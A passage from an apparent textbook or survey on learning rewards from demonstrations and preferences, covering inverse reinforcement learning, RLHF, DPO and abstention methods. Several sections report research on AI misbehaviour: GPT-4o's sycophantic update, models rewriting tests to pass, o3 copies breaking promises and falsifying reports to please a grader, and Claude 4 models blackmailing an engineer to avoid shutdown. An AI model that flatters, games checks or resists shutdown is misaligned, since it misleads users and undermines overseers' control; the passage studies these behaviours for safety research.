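If every task is the same, the learner never identifies the reward but doesn't need to, because it can repeat the first demonstration. Surprises occur when a task is unfamiliar in a way that matters. The person must notice each surprise, and the bound limits the number of surprises but not the damage each one does. In a version of the method for single attempts, the person demonstrates from the state where the learner made its mistake, much as in interactive imitation.

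### Imperfect teachers and adversarial training

Real teachers make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward that makes their behaviour exactly optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assumes that the teacher usually, but not always, does well. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. A trajectory worth one point more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely, and bad trajectories are less likely but still possible. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. An early application inferred route preferences from over 100,000 miles of GPS recordings of Pittsburgh taxis.

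Adversarial methods replace the list of features with a neural network, the *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish the teacher's behaviour from the learner's. The learner is rewarded for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's, and training alternates between the two. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Fu and colleagues point out that if GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner's behaviour from the teacher's and outputs 0.5 for every input. The learner then has a policy but no reward function to use in a new environment.

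Their own method, AIRL, splits the discriminator's score into a reward and a bonus of the form above, so that the bonus can absorb whatever is specific to the old environment. They also make the reward depend only on the state. In the doorway example, this would rule out the reward for turning left. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition, an inferred reward of this kind still leads to the best behaviour after any change in what actions do. But such a reward cannot penalise an action itself, so it could penalise rough handling of plates only if the state included something like the gripper's speed or force.

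A common test infers a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" walking, then disables two of the ant's legs. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL did far better than earlier methods in such tests. In *f-IRL* (2020), a related method, the disabled ant learned to crawl forward using its two bad legs as supports, with a gait very different from the demonstrations. Copying the demonstrated leg movements would have been useless, so this result illustrates the benefit that inverse reinforcement learning promises.

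Inferred rewards can transfer to a changed body or maze, but not reliably, and other researchers have had trouble repeating the successes. *f-IRL* could not match AIRL's published performance in its own runs. A variant of AIRL in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) failed to relearn walking after a change to the ant's body, and its results in a maze with moved walls varied widely. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the outcome can depend heavily on which standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy while the reward is inferred.

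### Doing better than the teacher

A method that looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal will tend to reproduce the teacher's shortcomings. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead use demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give higher total rewards to better demonstrations. The predicted probability that demonstration B is better than A is

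e^(total for B) / (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

If two demonstrations have total rewards of 3 and 5, the predicted probability that the teacher ranks the second higher is 88 per cent. A reward of zero everywhere would make this probability 50 per cent for every pair, so even one ranked pair is evidence against it.

If an owner puts 10, 14 and 18 plates in the rack in three attempts, ranked from worst to best, the network may learn that more plates are better. A robot trained on this reward could then aim for 25. In tests on Atari games and simulated walking robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration it was trained on. For the robots, the demonstrations came from another program early in its training and were ranked by their true scores. T-REX also tolerated errors in the ranking, and could learn from a novice's attempts as they improved by treating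 later ones as better.

The ranking shows which attempts were better, but not why. If the owner's best attempts were also the ones with the kitchen light on, the network could learn to reward light. Such a mistake matters more the further the robot goes beyond the demonstrations. Many reward models trained on people's comparisons, the subject of the next section, are based on the same formula.

### Inferring rewards for language models

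Developers often have good example answers but no program to check new ones. They usually fine-tune a model to predict the examples, which is behaviour cloning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so developers can extract a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. In most recent work, however, researchers train a separate critic or judge.

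*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model both to write answers and to act as a critic that tries to tell them from an expert's. The writer gets a reward when the critic is wrong or calls a tie. In a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, the model solved 54.4 per cent of problems, compared with 40.7 per cent after fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent after training with a program that checked the answers. It learned to try combinations and backtrack, although the expert answers contained no reasoning to copy. On harder mathematics problems, the largest model reached 57.5 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent when trained with a checker.

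*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap on some tasks with a separate, often larger judge.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Learned judge only | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Arithmetic puzzles written as code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula from its structure | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

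Larger judges' scores tracked correctness more closely, even though the judges received no correctness labels. But plain imitation did best on the molecule task (last row), perhaps because that task requires less reasoning.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, got much less from a discriminator alone than Bou and colleagues did. When their model fixed bugs in programs, it learned to make small edits as people do, but its fixes were not correct more often. It also improved little on arithmetic puzzles similar to those in the table. The two groups used different models and lengths of training, so it is unclear why their results differed. The size of the discriminator may be part of the reason, since Bou and colleagues scored only 71.8 per cent on the puzzles with a small one.

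Damani and colleagues had better results when they multiplied the discriminator's score by the result of an automatic test. Correct bug fixes rose from 50 to 65 per cent, and the edits stayed small. In their puzzles, where the model could cheat by rewriting the test, models trained on the test alone did so in over 96 per cent of cases. Adding the discriminator cut this to 1 per cent, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Inferring what good answers look like can therefore help prevent models from exploiting a badly written reward.

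The inferred reward can be exploitable too. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a method close to Abbeel and Ng's, with eight features that include an answer's helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. The inferred reward favoured longer answers. Training with that reward fixed raised the average answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Repeatedly refitting the reward to the model's latest answers kept the average near 648.

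An AI judge preferred the refitted model's answers to the original model's in 85.8 per cent of decided comparisons. The figure was 79.0 per cent for fine-tuning alone and 58.1 per cent with the fixed reward. Another AI model wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well the method would infer a person's goals.

Refitting prevents the learner from exploiting an old reward, but it also makes the reward depend on the learner's current mistakes. As with GAIL, the reward becomes less informative as the learner comes to resemble its teacher, so developers cannot simply reuse the final version for a different task. These language-model experiments mostly tested new questions of the same kind as those in training, a much easier test than disabling the ant's legs.

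Developers who want to reuse an inferred reward need to be able to check what it rewards. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the inferred reward as a computer program. Policies trained with these rewards performed well in simulated control tasks and on Android phone tasks. A person could read such a program to see whether it rewards reaching the dishwasher or turning left, and correct it before using the robot in another house.

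## From one teacher's feedback to preference training of language models

Developers train chat models with the same signals people use to teach robots. People write example answers for a model to copy and choose between answers it has written. Reinforcement learning then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. These methods descend from TAMER and other work on learning from a single teacher, and they share a weakness with that work. As the model's answers change, training depends increasingly on predicted scores for answers that nobody has judged.

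### From button presses to comparisons

A TAMER learner needs a teacher who watches nearly everything it does, which is impossible if the learner must play an Atari game for thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge less than 1 per cent of the learner's behaviour and trained a reward model to score the rest. They name TAMER as an earlier method that learned a reward function from people, though in much simpler tasks.

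Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The learner attempts the task, and reinforcement learning trains its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from these attempts, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

Unlike TAMER, this learner also counts the rewards predicted for future steps. It therefore treats people's comments as payoffs, as the payoff learners did when they got stuck repeating loops of actions that earned praise. Comparisons avoid one cause of these loops, people's tendency to praise more than they blame. If two clips are equally long, a generous judge who adds 0.3 to every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change.

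On eight simulated robot tasks, learners trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the learner did better with people's comparisons than with the game's own score, because people favoured any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

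Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. They chose comparisons over scores mainly because they found that people could be consistent much more easily when comparing than when scoring. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) adds that comparing whole stretches of behaviour is less demanding than comparing single actions, because the person can see the outcome.

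### How a reward model learns from choices

The reward model gives each clip, or each written answer, a score. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is a shorter form of the formula that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. A gap of 1.1 gives about 75 per cent, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score does not change the percentage.

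Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable, using the same logarithmic loss as behaviour cloning. When the two scores differ by 1.1, the loss is 0.29 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.39 if they chose the other. People sometimes press the wrong button even when one option is much better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of choices were random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice from exceeding 95 per cent.

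The formula also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that this is unreasonable when developers combine choices from many people. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and a reward model trained on them would give all three answers the same score.

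### From game clips to written answers

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with demonstrations. The learner first imitated people, then improved using a reward model. Other researchers applied preference training to language models, at first for tasks such as summarising text.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same order to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Each stage has a clear ancestor:

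| Stage | Prompts used for InstructGPT | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote | About 13,000 | Behaviour cloning |
| Train a reward model on people's rankings of the model's answers | About 33,000 | TAMER's feedback model, trained on comparisons instead of button presses |
| Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores | About 31,000, without human labels | Reinforcement learning on a learned reward, as in the 2017 experiments |

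A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons for training the reward model. Developers often build the reward model from the language model itself, replacing the layer that outputs a probability for each token with one that outputs a single number. This number is a score for the complete answer, given the prompt.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. In tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

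The training carried over to some unfamiliar prompts. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. People who had supplied no training data preferred its answers about as often as the contractors did. But it could still answer a question as if its false premise were true. Ouyang and colleagues caution that it learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

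Preference training is now one of several stages of language model training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as mainly shaping style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers also use reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks an answer, for instance by running tests on code. The book also covers on-policy distillation, which is closer to DAgger.

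### The penalty for leaving the imitation policy

If reinforcement learning pursued only the reward model's score, the policy could move a long way from the answers people had judged. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the imitation policy from the first stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer is twenty times as likely under π as under π₀, its penalty is 0.1 · ln 20, or about 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

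The policy that maximises this quantity gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the imitation policy gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 1.1 points higher. The table shows how often the best policy would give the higher-scoring one, if these were the only two answers:

| β | Share of the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|
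| 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 99.998% |

When the penalty is weak, even a small difference in score means the model almost never gives the lower-scoring answer, although a quarter of people might prefer it. However weak the penalty, the model still cannot give an answer that the imitation policy would never give. A later section covers how much this protects against serious harm.

### Direct preference optimisation

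The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + an amount that depends only on the prompt

When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the last amount cancels, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores in the comparison formula. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy this way on a fixed set of comparisons. It needs no separate reward model and no new answers from the language model during training.

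Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The implied score gap is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted 80 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If a person did choose A, training moves the probabilities a little further in the same direction.

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same solution under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy. Yet in many published studies, methods that train a reward model and then generate new answers do better. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

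Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. For example, a reward model might learn from a few comparisons that every figure in a summary should appear in the original article, but writing a good summary that obeys this rule takes more skill. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by some simple rule, whereas DPO has to find a good policy directly from the comparisons. The researchers tested several explanations on a summarisation task, using the same optimiser for both methods, and found the least evidence against this one. They don't rule out other contributing factors.

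### When scores rise but answers get worse

Like TAMER's feedback model, a reward model scores kinds of answers that no person has judged. Reinforcement learning makes its errors on those answers more serious because it searches for high scores, and the reward model can give an answer a high score by mistake.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 equally good answers to a question, and a reward model scores them with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring answer's score is about 3.2 points too high. The reward model then predicts that people would prefer this answer to a typical one 96 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent. With only ten answers, the highest score is about 1.5 points too high on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set therefore selects for larger errors, even if the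 reward model is right on average.

This is *over-optimisation*, in which the predicted score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. The previous section gave an example, in which answers nearly tripled in length during training on a fixed reward.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the learner in Pong sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. The comparisons came from an earlier policy, and the reward model had captured only part of what made play good.

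To remedy this, Christiano and colleagues collected fresh comparisons throughout training, which applies DAgger's idea to a reward model. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the length of training doubled. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

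Ouyang and colleagues could likewise repeat the last two stages, collecting rankings of the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model. Most of their comparisons used answers from the imitation policies, and only some used answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The penalty slows the policy's movement away from judged answers, and new comparisons extend the range in which the reward model's scores are reliable, but neither helps when people prefer the wrong answer.

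### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

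The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how a change of weights can do this, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Flattering answer's advantage |
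|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery, although most of the weight is still on the main signal.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because the user trial had gone well. That trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. If users reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well both in training and in a user trial.

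In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. More comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. Its account of the causes was an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations.

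### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

In 2025 several groups compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written answers. In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. The prompt always stated the current rule. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed instructions through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

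The table gives the results under the new rule as the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps.

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

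Fine-tuning failed to teach the model the new rule and also made it lose an ability it already had. The training answers all followed one rule, so a model could match them perfectly while ignoring the rule stated in its prompt. But the reward in reinforcement learning was also based on only one rule, so it didn't encourage the model to use the stated rule any more than fine-tuning did. The amount of variety in the training tasks therefore can't explain the difference between the two methods' results.

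Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*, based on experiments that measured how much models forget. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When models performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills, even without a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

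A small experiment shows why. A network classified pictures of handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit with the same parity. For a picture of a 4, "0" and "8" were as correct as "4". Fine-tuning trains the network towards whichever correct digit the data set happens to use. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the correct ones. If the network already tends to output "4", it can keep doing so, and the rest of its behaviour changes less than it would with fine-tuning.

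A model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot, whichever way it was trained. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment and 71 per cent with language models. In the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

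*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Fine-tuning on new answers that the model wrote at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, but fine-tuning on answers that the original model wrote before training was not enough. Shenfeld and colleagues tested another explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model also learns from its wrong answers. In their experiments, a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's correct answers kept the same advantage.

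The slogan that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises is therefore too strong. The evidence favours training on answers close to what the model would already write, which reinforcement learning does automatically. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also seeks an explanation in the training data, and proposes filtering the examples to close the gap. It notes that fine-tuning small models on a stronger model's answers can improve their reasoning more than reinforcement learning does.

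Chu and colleagues used only one base model, and reinforcement learning improved its performance on the card game by just 3 or 4 percentage points. They also found that fine-tuning had to come first, because otherwise the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work. The two methods are better seen as successive stages than as alternatives.

### Learning to please the grader

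A model trained to get high scores might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The *grader* is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same. The robot faced the same problem when the owner always turned left to the dishwasher, and it needed a second kitchen to infer the goal.

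In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research created something like the second kitchen for language models. They studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped.

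Both versions then faced the same test. To begin a programming task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Copy of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
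| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. When it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, it usually broke its word. In a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, the difference between these two conditions was again small for the early copy and large for the late one.

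To check whether later copies had simply absorbed the documents better, Højmark and colleagues put the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in conflict over harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so better absorption of the documents in general is unlikely to explain the shift.

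The method also gave sensible results on models with a known history. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, one model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the other's rose from 2 to 15. The method was less reliable on a model that the researchers had trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader in three of four tests.

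The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They are not direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, or about preference training on people's comparisons. Fine-tuning on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the results show that good behaviour in a test can depend on what a model has learned about the grader. More training on similar tests might then teach it only what graders reward in those tests.

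### Which alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would improve behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. Anthropic's earlier Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of these models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, but in the dilemmas they could act on their own, for instance by sending emails.

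Kutasov and colleagues think the models had too little guidance for such situations and fell back on patterns from their original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

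| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Demonstrating the right action in similar situations helped surprisingly little. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, yet these examples worked as well as the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader automated test of misbehaviour.

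The content of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the advice, then revised each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

Training directly on situations like the test also makes a low score on it less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differed in other ways as well, so this comparison is only suggestive.

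Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Varying the chats used in safety training helped too, even when the only additions were more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need.

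These results qualify the case against fine-tuning on demonstrations, because they show that examples can change behaviour in very different situations. Examples seem to do this when they contain reasons that also apply in those situations. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure why some of their methods work, and they tested only Anthropic's models on a limited set of scenarios. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

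## Stopping or asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Training on reasons can help a learner act well in new situations, but sometimes the teacher's demonstrations and feedback don't determine the right action. A learner that must always act then has to guess. The alternative is *abstention*, in which the learner stops or hands over to the teacher.

### Why more demonstrations cannot settle the question

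As in the earlier doorway example, two owners who want different things can give identical demonstrations in the old kitchen. Suppose that no state in the new kitchen matches any state in those demonstrations, and that the first owner would put the plates in the upper rack there and the second in the lower rack. Any training method produces the same robot for both. If that robot picks the upper rack with probability p, it errs with probability 1 − p for the first owner and p for the second, so its chance of error is at least 50 per cent for one of them.

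With ten separate choices of this kind, there are 1,024 possible owners who agree about everything in the old kitchen. Any robot gets five of the ten choices wrong on average across these owners.

Most real moves are less drastic. The plates and the gripper stay the same, so the robot could still do part of the job if it stopped when it reached a situation its guidance didn't cover.

### How SeqRejectron decides when to stop

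Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, start from this impossibility and propose an algorithm called SeqRejectron. It needs ordinary demonstrations from the training environment, which contain the teacher's states and actions, and recordings of the same teacher in the new environment, which contain only the states. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows what a driver saw but not how the driver moved the wheel.

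1. Keep every policy in the class that matches the teacher's action at every step of every demonstration.
2. Pick one of these policies, the *base policy*, to control the robot.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a few of the other remaining policies as *validators*.
4. Before each step, work out what the base policy and each validator would do.
5. If they all agree, carry out the action. At the first disagreement, stop.

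For example, "use the rack on the left" and "use the rack with the tallest slots" may both fit every demonstration in the old kitchen. If the tallest slots are on the right in the new dishwasher, the two policies select different racks, so the robot stops while still holding the plate.

Choosing the validators is the hard part. If every remaining policy were a validator, the robot would never depart from the teacher, because the teacher's own policy is one of them. But the robot would keep stopping even in the old kitchen, because a large class nearly always contains some policy that fits the demonstrations and does something odd in the next state. SeqRejectron looks for a small set of validators such that, on nearly all the new recordings, at least one of them disagrees with the base policy no later than the teacher's policy would.

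It has to do this without knowing which policy is the teacher's. Suppose someone draws ten validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution of policies. The challenger is no more likely than any of the validators to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the chance that it disagrees before all ten is at most one in eleven. Combined with the minimax theorem from game theory, this argument gives a way of drawing validators that works against every possible challenger, including the teacher's policy. The number of validators needed depends on how often the designer will tolerate a late stop, not on the length of the task.

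### A guarantee with numbers

Goel and colleagues set two requirements. *Completeness* means that the learner rarely stops in the training environment. *Soundness* means that, until it stops, the learner incurs little more cost in the new environment than the teacher would. Neither requirement is enough alone, because a robot could be perfectly sound by never moving or perfectly complete by never stopping.

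Let N be the number of policies in the class, m the number of demonstrations, n the number of recordings from the new environment and C the largest possible cost of one attempt. The designer picks a tolerance η for late stops. For a deterministic teacher whose policy is in the class, define

Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) · ln N + ln(5/δ)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

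stopping rate in the training environment ≤ Z/m

extra cost before stopping in the new environment ≤ C · (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

apart from a small error that more computation can make negligible.

With a million policies, η = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bracket in Z is 7 × 20 + 1 = 141 and ln N is 13.8, so Z is about 1,953. With 40,000 recordings of each kind, the stopping rate is at most 4.9 per cent. The three terms of the second limit are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15, so the extra cost is at most about 35 per cent of C.

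A household recording one load a day would take 110 years to collect 40,000 demonstrations, and few owners would accept a possible loss of a third of their crockery. With 1,000 recordings of each kind, the limit on the stopping rate would be 195 per cent, which is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Behaviour cloning had a limit of 14 per cent for a million policies and a thousand demonstrations, but only if the environment stayed the same. Covering every possible change takes a lot of data, and Goel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Even with the best tolerance, halving both limits takes roughly four times as many recordings.

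The theorem is therefore useful mainly because it proves that a guarantee is possible under any change, and that the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. Developers can get much tighter figures for a particular robot by testing it. A few hundred runs in the old kitchen would measure its stopping rate well.

The recordings from the new environment are the most awkward requirement, because they may not exist before the robot arrives. If an owner has to load the new dishwasher on camera, it would be better to record the actions too and train on them. SeqRejectron makes most sense where people already perform the task in the new setting and the recordings lack only their actions. It also gives no useful limit on how often the learner stops after a large change, so the learner could stop in every attempt.

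When a teacher's actions vary, the agent needs a less strict rule than stopping at the first disagreement. In Goel and colleagues' method, the agent measures the difference between the base policy and each validator by the squared Hellinger distance, adds up these differences, and stops when the total exceeds a limit. If one policy is split 50–50 between two racks and another 60–40, each such choice adds about 0.005, so the agent could make about a hundred of them before reaching a limit of 0.5.

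### Tests on five simulated tasks

The exact algorithm is impractical for neural networks, so Goel and colleagues tested an approximation. They trained several networks on 30 demonstrations and used some of the networks as validators. When the rule stopped the learner, an expert took over. The researchers chose the budget using only the familiar environment, aiming for a handover in at most 5 per cent of attempts there.

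| Task | Change | Share of the gap to the expert closed | Handovers in familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These are good results for so few demonstrations, but the theory contributed less to them than one might expect. The careful choice of validators clearly beat a random choice from the same networks on just one task, Pendulum. On the other four, the difference was within the noise.

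The validators' ability to disagree mattered more. On BipedalWalker, validators that were only trained on different samples of the demonstrations closed 16 per cent of the gap. This rose to 51 per cent when they were also trained to disagree with the base policy on the recordings from the new environment.

### Asking when a state is new or risky

Other methods assume that a teacher is available while the learner works. In DAgger, the teacher labels everything the learner does. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot decide when to call for help, using two tests:

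- *Novelty.* Several networks train on different samples of the teacher's data. If their proposed actions vary a lot, the state is probably unlike those in the data.
- *Risk.* Another network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state, with later success counting for less. Risk is 1 minus this estimate.

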